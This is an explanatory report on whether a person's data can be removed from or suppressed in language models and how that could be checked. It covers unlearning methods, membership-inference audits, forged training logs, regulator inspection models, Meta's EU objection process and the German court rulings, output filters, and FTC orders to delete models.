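The costs in this table come from very different models, so they show orders of magnitude only.

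| Method | Cost | Guarantee | What audits found | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | About $2.75 million for Olmo 3, perhaps $500 million for a frontier model | Exact for the records removed | Almost no residue (0.002 to 0.003 bits), but the model can still guess, and can recite text that has near-copies in the retain set | Any model the developer can afford to train again. The near-copy experiment used 1.6 billion weights |
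| Sharded training | A fraction of a full run, until about three deletions per shard | Exact, compared with a reference model that is also sharded | Little direct testing. A related design with an external database still gave 13.6% of deleted answers when the database held many related entries | 37 billion weights (FlexOlmo), for whole collections and not for one person |
| Certified removal | Half a second per record for a linear classifier, up to most of a training run for a neural network | A bound on the difference from retraining | Very small measured ε where the assumptions hold | About 11 million weights |
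| Approximate unlearning | About $6 of computing for Olmo 3, plus tuning and testing | None | Residues of 0.07 to 0.45 bits, more leakage with repeated sampling, and recovery of much of the text after 4-bit compression | 14 billion weights |

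## Can the person or a regulator check that the data are gone?

Researchers who audit unlearning usually have the weights, the deleted data and a reference model. Nora has only a chat window and an email from the developer saying it has honoured her objection. She can type in the text that came before her signature and see whether the chatbot completes her email address. If it does, she has reason to question the developer's assurance, but if it doesn't, she has learned little, because a model cannot recite most of its training data even when nothing has been deleted.

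### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference looks for fainter signs that a text was in the training set. A model usually has a slightly lower loss on text it was trained on than on similar text from elsewhere, so the simplest test flags a text as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

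*EL-MIA* (2025), a study of membership inference for sensitive personal details, gives some typical figures. On a model with 410 million weights, its best test had a true positive rate of 8.1% at a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose an auditor applies a test this good to 2,000 forum posts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 posts in the training set | 81 | 919 |
| 1,000 posts not in the training set | 50 | 950 |

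A flagged post has a 62% chance of being a member (81 out of 131), compared with 50% before the test. An unflagged post still has a 49% chance. The test therefore can't prove that the developer used a post. It is even worse at proving that a post is gone, because it fails to flag 92% of members even before any unlearning.

Nora could pool the results for her forty posts. Assuming those results were independent, she would get five or more flags about 22% of the time if the developer had used her posts, and 5% of the time if it hadn't. This is a better test, but it would still miss most cases in which the developer had used her posts, and results for forty posts by one person about one illness are not really independent.

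Stronger tests need far more computing power. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights on random subsets of a web collection. Any given document was in the training data of some models but not others. The test checks which of these two groups the target model's loss on the document resembles more. The paper reports the AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random document from the training data above a random one that was not in it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

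When the models trained on each document once, as is common in large runs, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, with the largest model at 0.553. When a small model trained twice on half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, so Nora's repeated signature should be easier to detect than any single post. But the team used 128 comparison models for each test, and training 128 versions of Olmo 3 would cost about $350 million.

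Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues point out that these studies took their non-members from text dated after the model's cutoff, so the tests may have detected newer text instead of membership.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. A single text leaves little signal in a huge training set, and the web is full of near-copies, so a post that the developer never collected may overlap heavily with one that it did.

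Nora doesn't lose much by seeing only the chatbot's words. A test in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) uses only the output text and did about as well as tests that use the model's probabilities.

Even a perfect membership test would not show her whether the model can disclose her data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a test detects a text and how easily someone can extract it. The experiments in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) produced extreme cases. Every membership test flagged one planted text that the extraction attempts could not recover. No test that an ordinary auditor could run detected another planted text, yet a single prompt made the model reproduce it word for word.

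### Why the weights cannot prove unlearning

A regulator could demand the weights themselves. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that even these cannot prove that a developer has unlearned a record. Their argument runs as follows:

1. On a common definition, a developer has unlearned a record if training without that record could have produced the weights it now has.
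2. A training step uses its batch of records only to calculate an average gradient.
3. A different batch, without the record, can have almost the same average gradient.
4. By finding a substitute for every batch that contained the record, the developer can write a training history that leaves the record out and ends at the same weights.
5. The same weights therefore count as both unlearned and not unlearned, and nobody can tell which by inspecting them.

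The earlier model with a single constant w, fitted by least squares, shows how a substitute batch works. The gradient for a record x is 2(w − x), so a batch containing 2 and 6 has an average gradient of 2(w − 4). A batch containing 3 and 5 has the same average gradient, whatever w is. A developer that trained on the 6 could therefore claim to have used 3 and 5, and all the weights it logged would be consistent with that claim.

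With real data the match is approximate. Thudi and colleagues tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To hide one image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the original weights by only about 0.000001.

Larger batches make this easier because averages over many records vary less, and language models are trained with very large batches. If a developer swapped one of Nora's posts for another of the same length in a batch of 8 million tokens, the average gradient would change by 1/32,000 of the difference between the two posts' gradients.

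Thudi and colleagues call this forging. It also undermines training logs, which record the batches and intermediate weights so that an inspector can repeat individual steps. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the inspector has to tolerate small errors, and a forged step may fall within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can support only the claim that it ran a particular procedure, so auditors should check the procedure.

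Later work has mostly questioned how good the forgeries are. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that an inspector can easily detect current ones because their gradients are not close enough to the originals. Better substitutes may exist in theory, but the developer would have to find ones made of permissible data, which for a language model means readable text. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that suitable substitutes are rare and become much rarer as the tolerance shrinks. This makes an accidental match unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that a developer could not find one by searching.

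The disagreement is therefore about how exactly an inspector can repeat a training step. Current forgeries fail inspection if honest reruns match to the last digit, but forgeries pass if honest reruns on a large cluster differ from one another by more than a forgery differs from an honest run.

The definition in the first premise also has a problem, because even if some possible training history without Nora leads to these weights, that history may be very unlikely. Exact unlearning and certified removal avoid this problem by requiring the right probability distribution over models. But that distribution is a property of the procedure, and nobody can tell from one finished model which procedure produced it. Thudi and colleagues make the same point about certified methods, saying that someone must still verify that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

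An auditor can still find a failure. If the model completes Nora's email address, her problem remains, regardless of its training history.

### What an audit can reveal about other people

Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider a developer that makes only part of the change that proper unlearning requires, and an outside auditor who tries to detect this by asking the model questions. They prove that, for models with a bowl-shaped loss, the questions that expose the developer also reveal whether certain other people's records are in the training set.

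This happens because the answers that depend most on Nora's data also depend on any record that pushed the weights in a similar direction. Let α be the auditor's chance of passing bad unlearning, α′ its chance of failing good unlearning, and β its advantage over guessing whether another person's record is in the training set. For large datasets, ignoring small error terms:

β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′)

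κ = |ρ| / (1 − η) · (size of the other record's gradient) / (size of the removed records' combined gradient)

Here ρ measures how closely the two gradients align, from −1 to 1, and η is the share of the unlearning that the developer carried out. An auditor that never errs must learn at least min(κ, 1) about the other record, and one that learns nothing about any aligned record can't detect cheating.

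In their experiments, κ was at least 0.2 for the most exposed records when a request covered up to a tenth of the data. If the auditor's two error rates add up to 10%, β is at least 0.18. If such a record was equally likely to be in the training set or not, the auditor could then say correctly which was the case at least 59% of the time.

Most records had a ρ close to zero and were barely exposed. The people at risk are those whose data resemble the removed data, such as another forum member with a history like Nora's. Removing more records at once exposes each person less, because κ falls with the square root of the number removed.

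The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but Tang and colleagues found the same trade-off in classifiers of shopping records and small photographs. They did not test language models. Adding noise to the answers doesn't help, because it also makes cheating harder to detect, and the auditor can compensate for the noise by asking more questions.

How much this matters depends on the training data. Learning that a public post was in a general web crawl reveals little. But if a company fine-tuned a model on the epilepsy forum, knowing that someone's posts were in the training set amounts to knowing their diagnosis. This also matters less when the auditor is a data protection authority, which can demand to see the training data anyway.

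A developer who leaves the old model available alongside the new one can cause a similar leak, even without an audit. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who can query both models learns more about who is in the retain set than they would from either model alone. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) finds that unlearning also leaves detectable traces in a model's answers and activations. An auditor could use these traces to confirm that the developer had applied an unlearning method, but not that the method had worked.

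### Evidence for one request

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a developer owes each person evidence that it has acted on their request. Their evidence is the gap between the old model and the new one on that person's text:

G = average over the tokens of [log p(old model) − log p(new model)]

If the old model gave each token a probability of 60% and the new one gives it 6%, G is about 2.3. The developer can show that G is large for the deleted text and close to zero for retained text.

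They used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, to score eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: this separation, forgetting, retention, and how well each method hides the unlearning from strangers. No method did well on all four. Three methods, including gradient ascent, left too little separation to serve as evidence.

Their remedy has two stages. The developer first trains the unlearned model further until G reaches 6 on the deleted text, which makes each token about 400 times less likely than before, while keeping G near zero elsewhere. Then, when someone asks a question, the *original* model drafts an answer. The system rejects any draft with a large gap and has the model write another without the rejected words. With a Llama 3 model of 8 billion weights, the remedy raised the average forgetting and retention scores from about 0.75 to about 0.90.

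This is weak evidence for Nora. The developer calculates G from two models that only it holds, so she has to trust both the figure and that the developer tested the system it really uses. The developer has also trained the model to produce the figure it shows her. A large gap proves that the model has changed, but not that it resembles one that never trained on her posts. If the old model barely remembered a post, even proper retraining would leave almost no gap, and the developer would have nothing to show her. The original model also still drafts every answer, so the scheme suppresses her data without removing it.

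Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, propose a stricter audit that first checks whether the membership test works. They fine-tuned two models, with about 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 texts, then retrained them without 200 of those texts. On a retrained model, a sound membership test should not be able to distinguish the 200 deleted texts from other texts the model never trained on, so its AUC should be close to 0.5. They accept an AUC from 0.45 to 0.55.

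With scientific abstracts, the AUC was 0.47 for both models. With book extracts, it was 0.12 for the first model and 0.26 for the second, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion. This is probably because the comparison books came from a different population. Replacing them with unused books from the same source raised the second model's AUC from 0.26 to 0.52.

Once the test is sound, an unlearned model must meet all of these conditions in the same run:

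- The membership test has an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the deleted texts moves at least half as far as retraining would move it, while the loss on retained texts moves at most a fifth of that distance.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rises by no more than 10% on retained and unrelated texts.

Retraining passed in all three runs on the abstracts, but no tested setting of three approximate methods did. These methods included gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with training on retained text. In one series, four of the seven gradient-ascent settings passed the membership test on average, but they multiplied perplexity on retained text by between 13 and 49 million. A badly damaged model can therefore appear to have forgotten the data.

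Under this scheme, Nora would receive a pass or fail result from someone with access to both models, the training records and the retrained controls. That access is sensitive because comparing the models before and after retraining can help reveal which texts were deleted. Gulati and Wunder used this comparison to rank deleted texts above retained ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. But they estimate that if about one text in 100 had been deleted, only 37% to 79% of the flagged texts would be deleted ones.

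The scheme covers only fine-tuning data. An auditor could use the same few controls to validate the test for many requests, but for data from Olmo 3's pretraining, each control would require a full training run.

### How often should a regulator inspect?

A regulator can't check every request. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin and colleagues model its choice as a game. The developer chooses ε, the bound from certified removal (a higher value means weaker removal). The regulator chooses a number of inspections, m, each of which costs c, and collects a fine p if any of them finds a violation. In the model, a single inspection misses incomplete removal with probability e^(−ε), so the chance of detection is:

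1 − e^(−mε)

If the regulator maximises its expected fines minus its costs, the best number of inspections is

m = (1/ε) · ln(p·ε/c)

as long as ε is greater than c/p. Otherwise inspections cost more than they bring in, and the regulator makes none. The table applies these formulas to a fine 100 times the cost of an inspection.

| ε | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
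| 0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.027 | 37 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 90% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 99.8% |

As more people ask for deletion, proper unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more, so the developer chooses a higher ε. Beyond a certain point, the violation becomes so easy to detect that the regulator does best by inspecting less. Lin and colleagues say this is consistent with a recent fall in audits in China while deletion requests grew, though the fall could have many other causes. Inspecting less is best only for the regulator's budget, while the people who objected get weaker removal and fewer inspections.

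In the model, announcing the number of inspections in advance works better than keeping it secret, because knowing the number can push the developer towards better unlearning. In simulations, both sides were better off when the number was announced.

The calculation assumes that inspections are independent, that each is as powerful as theory allows, and that false alarms are negligible. Current membership tests for language models are far from meeting these conditions. With a false positive rate of 5%, 37 independent inspections would wrongly fail an honest developer 85% of the time, because failing one is enough. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeating a test on the same model would also tend to repeat the same mistakes.

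### Checking the procedure

The GDPR requires the controller to be able to demonstrate its compliance, so the developer has to show what it did, and Nora doesn't have to prove that her posts are still in the model. This fits the conclusion that auditors should check procedures, and it makes the developer's records more useful than any test Nora could run.

The records needed to check deletion and exclusion can be simple. An inspector can search the stored dataset for Nora's posts and check that the files used for the next training run match the ones searched. Retraining is harder to verify, but the inspector doesn't have to repeat all of it. At $2 per chip-hour, rerunning 1,000 consecutive steps of Olmo 3's training would cost about $3,300. If the developer had secretly used each of Nora's forty posts once and forged those steps in the log, one such check would have about a 6% chance of including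 a forged step. Fifty checks at random points would raise the chance to about 95% and cost about $170,000. The inspector would still have to repeat the steps precisely enough to recognise the forgery.

The regulator could also choose the random order of the data after the objection arrives, so the developer could not present the old run as a new one. The developer could still include Nora's forty posts in the new run, but it would gain almost nothing from them and would have had to retrain anyway.

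Cryptography may eventually replace some of these checks. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The design includes defences against two known ways of forging batches. Such a proof can show which records went into a calculation, but not where they came from, so a copy of Nora's post under another name could still be among them. Thudi and colleagues therefore expect auditors to need rules about the origin of data as well.

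With approximate unlearning, an inspector could repeat the procedure for a few dollars of computing. But this would prove only that the developer ran the method, which doesn't guarantee that the data are gone. The inspector would also have to test the model, preferably with access to its weights. Goel and colleagues compare this access to having the source code in software security, where reading the code gives much stronger assurance than attacking a program from outside.

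## What have companies, regulators and courts done with objections?

Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts has produced Europe's fullest public record of what happens to objections. The Irish regulator and two German courts were involved, and Meta offered adult users across the EU a form for objecting.

### From the 2024 pause to the 2025 notice

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its main supervisor under the GDPR, that it wanted to train its language model on adults' public posts. On 10 June it announced that training would start on 26 June. After the DPC and a German consumer organisation raised concerns, Meta paused the plan. The DPC welcomed the pause on 14 June in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). It then requested the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, on when a trained model counts as anonymous.

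Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced in April that training would go ahead, and Meta later confirmed that it would start on 27 May. Users would get a notice linking to an objection form, could object "at any time", and wouldn't need to repeat earlier objections. Meta also overstated the EDPB's opinion by writing that it had affirmed the company's original approach. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the opinion gave general criteria for authorities to apply, and Meta revised its plans afterwards. The changes included a simpler form that worked inside the apps, a longer notice period, and filters on the dataset and the model's outputs.

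HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide for users from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, explains that people could give reasons on the form but did not have to. In this respect the form was less demanding than Article 21, so someone who objected before 27 May got something close to the unconditional prior objection that the EDPB now recommends.

### The Cologne judgment

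Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that had complained in 2024, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training started. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court made only a summary assessment, and Meta only had to show that its account of the facts was more likely true than not.

The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building a chatbot adapted to regional habits and needed large amounts of user data to do it. In weighing that interest against the users' interests, the court found that anyone who posted publicly after 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced, had to expect that their posts might be used for AI training. It found no such expectation for older posts, but let Meta use them largely because users could keep them out by making them private or by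 objecting.

So whether Meta could lawfully use years of old posts depended on the objection being effective. The court considered about six weeks long enough for users to decide, although it recognised that ordinary users can hardly judge the technical questions. Anyone in doubt was free to object. Verbraucherzentrale NRW described cases in which the objection form had failed, but the court accepted Meta's sworn statement that the form worked apart from the usual error rate.

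The court acknowledged that people can't object to the use of what others post about them. Suppose Nora's friend mentions her diagnosis in a public Facebook post. Only the friend can object to Meta's use of that post or make it private. If Nora's running club mentions it on the club's page, nobody can object, because Meta doesn't offer the objection form for institutions' accounts. The court still considered the intrusion fairly minor, because the posts were already public and searchable, and a model is unlikely to reproduce information unchanged if it appears only once in a huge dataset. The experiments on memorisation support that last point for a friend's single remark, but less so for a name and address repeated under forty posts.

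Meta had also promised to "de-identify" the data, but it is unclear how much this protects people. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that names, email addresses, telephone numbers and similar details would enter the dataset only in an unstructured, "tokenized" form. This could mean replacing each name with a placeholder, as in privacy engineering, which would make Nora's signature useless to a stranger. It could also mean cutting text into pieces, as in language modelling, which happens to all training text and protects nobody. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, takes the promise to mean that Meta removes names and telephone numbers, but Meta acknowledges on its transparency page that its training data may include names. Both sides in Cologne agreed that the process falls short of anonymisation.

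### "Fading" and the sensitive data of third parties

The court conceded more than once that data already used for training can later be deleted from the model only to a limited extent. It said that this clearly calls a central right into question. But Meta had undertaken at the hearing to leave such data out of later training, which the court said would make the information "fade". The consumer organisation did not contest this in substance, and the court concluded that the undertaking at least reduced the danger of irreversible harm.

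Wei and colleagues found that models can forget text they saw only early in training. But this happens only if the developer keeps training the same weights. Once Meta stops training a model, the model retains whatever it has memorised. Meta has published the weights of many of its Llama models, and every downloaded copy retains the same information. Training a new model from scratch doesn't remove anything from the old one.

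The court was certain that the dataset would contain health data, which raised a separate problem under Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data. It accepted the "manifestly made public" exception for users who write publicly about their own health, but not for people whom others write about. For them, the court relied on *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling on search engines by the EU's Court of Justice. It held that, where a developer isn't looking for sensitive data, the ban applies only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed from the post or the training set.

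Nora would therefore have to discover her friend's post herself, realise that Meta might train on it, and ask Meta to leave it out before the training run. The court was not sure of its reading. It said that a referral to the Court of Justice should be considered in full proceedings, since none was possible in urgent ones. A commercial lawyer who welcomed the judgment told heise online that it remained to be seen whether the Court of Justice would support such a narrow reading of the ban.

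### The Schleswig ruling

A Dutch consumer foundation tried again on 27 June 2025, a month after the training began. On 12 August the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected its application as inadmissible for lack of urgency. The foundation had known of Meta's plan since mid-April, and German courts usually expect an application for urgent relief within about a month.

The court decided the case on the delay, so it did not have to rule on whether the training was lawful. Its remarks on that question aren't binding, but they went against Meta. Meta had conceded that its model might output personal data about private individuals, though it called the probability extremely low. The court inferred that the model itself must contain such data, although a model can also produce correct data by guessing. The court also thought that Article 9 in principle forbids training on sensitive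 data about people without accounts, whatever Meta's interests, which is nearly the opposite of the Cologne view.

Together, the two cases leave an organisation very little time to seek an urgent order. If it applies before training starts, the court has a few days to judge the developer's plan. An organisation that waits to see what the developer does may be too late for urgent relief, and the model can then stay in use throughout the full proceedings.

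### What an accepted objection changes

Neither court ordered Meta to do anything about existing models, so an objector gets what Meta has promised. In the form, as a user copied it in July 2025, Meta promises not to use the person's public information or conversations with its AI "for future development and improvement" of its generative models. The confirmation email repeats that wording. On its general page about objections, Meta adds that it will stop processing the data for the purpose in question. Meta does not promise in any of these texts to change a model it has already trained.

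HmbBfDI told users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that an objection has no effect on training that has already taken place. This appears to conflict with the authority's 2024 thesis that language models contain no personal data. The two positions are compatible if the influence that cannot be removed is not itself personal data, but few users would infer that from the word "incorporated". "Irrevocably" also overstates the technical limits, because Meta could retrain without the objector's posts, though the authority evidently did not expect it to.

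The table shows how the form would apply if Nora had also posted about her epilepsy on Facebook.

| Data | Effect of an accepted objection |
|---|---|
| Her own public posts, in future training | Meta leaves them out |
| Her conversations with Meta's chatbot, in future training | Meta leaves them out |
| A friend's public post about her | None, unless the friend also objects |
| Her running club's page | None |
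| Her posts on the epilepsy forum, if Meta collected them from the web | None. She needs a separate form that asks for more detail and supporting documents |
| Stored copies of her posts | Meta stops using them for AI, but she has to request erasure as well |
| Models already trained | No commitment |

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) told users that they could not object to the use of their chatbot conversations, but Meta's form and email say that an objection covers them. The second row of the table follows Meta's form and email.

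Meta accepts that a successful objection gives people the right to erasure under Article 17(1)(c), but tells them to request erasure in the free-text field when they submit the objection. Article 17 contains no such deadline, so an objector who leaves the field blank has not lost the right. Meta also does not treat a request about one particular piece of information as an objection. Nora therefore could not object only to the use of her posts about epilepsy, though she could make those posts private and leave the others public.

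She also could not easily find out which models had already been trained on her data when she objected. Meta adds training data "on a rolling, ongoing basis" and gives no single date for when it first used the data.

In October 2026 the form was still available, though not easy to reach. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, followed a route through Instagram's privacy centre, a "privacy rights request" and a list of questions. Two users who had objected told their followers that Meta had approved their requests by email. At least one of them first had to explain why they objected, so Meta may have become stricter about reasons since 2025. When Cole tried the form with an American account and a connection that appeared to come from London, and then with one through Belgium, she got an error message saying it was available only in certain regions.

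### Other developers' terms

Other companies also apply objections only to future training, and some say so more openly. When LinkedIn introduced an opt-out for AI training in September 2024, it told members that opting out would not affect training that had already happened. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their conversations. It explained that if someone later withdrew permission, it would stop using their stored conversations in future training, but their data would remain in models already trained and in training runs already under way. OpenAI's training setting for ChatGPT has likewise applied to new conversations.

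Anthropic's mention of training runs already under way matters because a large run takes weeks or months, and the company then offers the model for perhaps a year or longer. A person can therefore withdraw permission well before a model is released, and the company can still offer that model, trained on her conversations, until it is retired.

All these settings are for a company's own users. Nora's forum posts reached developers through a web crawl, and she may have no account with any of them. Developers usually offer people in her position a form to request that the chatbot's answers leave out their personal data.

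### How output filters work

A developer typically meets such a request with an output filter, which leaves the weights as they are. A typical system handles a question in these steps:

1. A check on the question looks for blocked names or for attempts to obtain private information.
2. The model drafts an answer.
3. A check on the draft compares it with a list of blocked strings, or a classifier estimates the probability that it discloses something private.
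4. If either check finds a match, the system refuses, cuts the answer short or has the model write another.

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still generating it, so the system must either hold back the latest few words until they pass the check or let the user see the answer stop midway.

The developer has to decide what exactly to block. The following rules are possible ones for Nora.

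| Rule | What it misses | Whom else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Block her email address | The address written out as "nora dot brennan at" | Almost nobody |
| Block "Nora Brennan" | "The woman from Galway who had a seizure at her sister's wedding" | Everyone else called Nora Brennan |
| Block her name near "epilepsy" or "seizure" | The name of her medication, or an answer in Irish | A neurologist called Nora Brennan |
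| Block private health details about any named person | Whatever the classifier fails to recognise | Patients who campaign publicly under their own names |

The first rule is the best of them because an email address is unique and has a fixed form. Instead of the address itself, the developer can store a hash, a code calculated from the address that is hard to reverse, and compare it with the hash of every email address in a draft. Hashing doesn't work for the last rule, because the same diagnosis can be worded in many ways, each with a different hash.

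Classifiers handle varied wording better, but they sometimes block harmless answers and sometimes miss private details. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million harmless answers a day that mention a person, and the classifier wrongly blocks one in 1,000. It would then block 100,000 harmless answers a day. The developer can reduce that number by raising the threshold for blocking, but then more private details get through.

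### Blocked namesakes and reworded answers

The drawbacks of blocking names became public in late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and unblocked it. Several other names stayed blocked at the time, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The block also affected everyone else who shared those names. Strangers could interfere with ChatGPT by putting a blocked name in faint print on an image, which could make it stop when it tried to describe the image.

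Rewording is harder to block. In 2022 Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that prevented models from repeating any long run of words from their training data. The models still produced near-copies with small changes in wording, spelling or spacing. A model's weights make many similar sentences likely, so when the filter blocks the most likely one, the model tends to produce another with the same meaning. A filter that only looks for Nora's exact sentences would probably have the same weakness.

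### False statements about real people

Two complaints by noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation, concern requests for correction. The first, from April 2024, was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date, arguing that it could not correct such data. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

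A block on all information about a person might be ideal for Nora, but for a public figure it would also hide things that people have good reason to know, so OpenAI's objection to it is fair. In making that objection, OpenAI also admitted that the filter could not separate one fact from another. It might do better today with classifiers that can judge the content of an answer.

The second, more serious complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children (Fortune, 2025). According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, OpenAI had since updated its model so that the claim no longer appeared, but noyb maintained the complaint. noyb asked the Norwegian authority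 to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it would stop producing such results.

Even perfect removal might not have helped Holmen. The murder story was probably not in the training data, so there was no record to remove, and a model retrained without every page about him could have invented something equally bad. A wrong date of birth raises the same problem. In these cases the person needs the model to behave differently from one retrained without their data, so suppression is the right remedy and the only question is how well it works.

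### Does a filter do what delisting does?

The Cologne court's comparison with search engines assumes that a request can still fix the problem. In *GC and Others*, four people had asked Google to remove links to pages about them, including press reports of a criminal conviction and of a past role in the Church of Scientology. The Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines too, but that they have to check a page only when someone asks, because they list pages that others have published. If the request succeeds, the search engine stops showing the link in searches for that person's name.

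Delisting is a kind of suppression. The page stays online, and someone who searches for "epilepsy forum Galway" can still find it. A filter can therefore be comparable to delisting even though it leaves the weights unchanged, as long as it protects Nora about as well. But it has several disadvantages in protecting her.

A search engine can remove one link from the results for one name and leave all other results in place, including pages about other Nora Brennans. An answer generated from a model's weights has no link to remove, so the developer has to describe the forbidden information in a rule, which has the problems set out above.

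Nora can also see a search engine's results for her name, find the link she dislikes and check later that it has gone. A chatbot's answers vary, so it may mention her diagnosis to a stranger but not to her, and she may never learn of the problem. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court made a related point, that people can find out what a search engine shows about them but not whether a model's training data include them.

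A search engine's operator controls its index, so a delisting applies to every user in the region the delisting covers. A company has similar control over a chatbot it hosts, but not over a model whose weights it has published, and Meta trains both kinds of model.

A filter therefore comes close to delisting for an email address in a hosted chatbot. It is a poorer substitute for a diagnosis, which the model can express in many ways, and it is no substitute once the weights are public. This weakens the Cologne court's argument. If the ban on using a third party's health data applies only after she makes a request, the request needs to be effective when she makes it. A request before training is effective, but third parties are the people least likely to know in time, because Meta sends its notices to its users and the posts about third parties are in other people's accounts.

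### What regulators have demanded

Regulators have had most success before training, or soon after it started. The DPC's concerns led to Meta's pause in 2024. In August that year, the DPC went to the Irish High Court over X's use of European users' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and made the commitment permanent a month later. The announced terms did not require X to retrain Grok or withdraw it.

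The latest intervention by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) follows the same pattern. On 4 December it disclosed, in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. An agent connected to someone's email also sees what other people have written to that person, and those people are unlikely to know. The DPC told the companies that such training would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also made commitments about health data and other special categories of data. The DPC did not name the companies, and the commitments are not formal orders, though it says it will act if necessary. It also reminded people of their right to opt out and encouraged them to look up each company's procedure.

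This protects people whose messages would otherwise have gone into training, but it doesn't protect Nora's forum posts, which were public. The reminder is most useful to people whose data no model has used yet.

Italy's data protection authority came closer to addressing models that had already been trained. After temporarily blocking ChatGPT in 2023, it required OpenAI to let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they had accounts. OpenAI also had to correct false information about people on request, or erase it if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said correction was impossible for the time being and offered erasure. The authority lifted the block without requiring changes to the model's weights. A year later, OpenAI told Schrems that it could only filter the model's outputs.

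Erasure is imperfect even in ordinary databases. In 2025, 32 authorities took part in a review of the right to erasure coordinated by the EDPB. The EDPB's 2026 report on the review found that organisations had trouble deleting data from backups and sometimes used weak anonymisation instead of deletion. A developer that has trouble finding Nora's posts in its backups can't credibly promise to remove them from its models.

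### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than any European authority, in settlements that required companies to destroy models as well as data:

- Everalbum ran a photo-storage app. It had used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition, and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts after telling them that it would delete them. Under the 2021 settlement it had to delete those photographs and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.
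- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. In 2022 it agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from them and pay $1.5 million.
- Rite Aid, a chain of pharmacies, had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. In 2023 it accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and had to delete the images it had collected, along with any models built from them.

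Everalbum is the most similar of these cases to Nora's, because part of the complaint was that the company had ignored people who wanted to leave. Deleting the model also solves the technical problem completely, because nobody has to trace one person's influence through the weights or check that an unlearning method worked.

But the FTC acted against practices that affected large groups of people, and the models were specialised tools that the companies could do without. A general-purpose language model has many other users, so a European authority would find it hard to show that such an order was a proportionate response to an objection over forty posts.

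Some developers have been ordered to delete everything and others have made promises about the future, but no authority or court appears to have ordered a developer to remove one person's data from the weights of a large language model. noyb's request in the Holmen case comes fairly close, but noyb asked for fine-tuning to stop false statements, which would suppress output rather than remove data. An authority that wanted to order removal would have to specify a method and find a way to check that the developer had carried it out.
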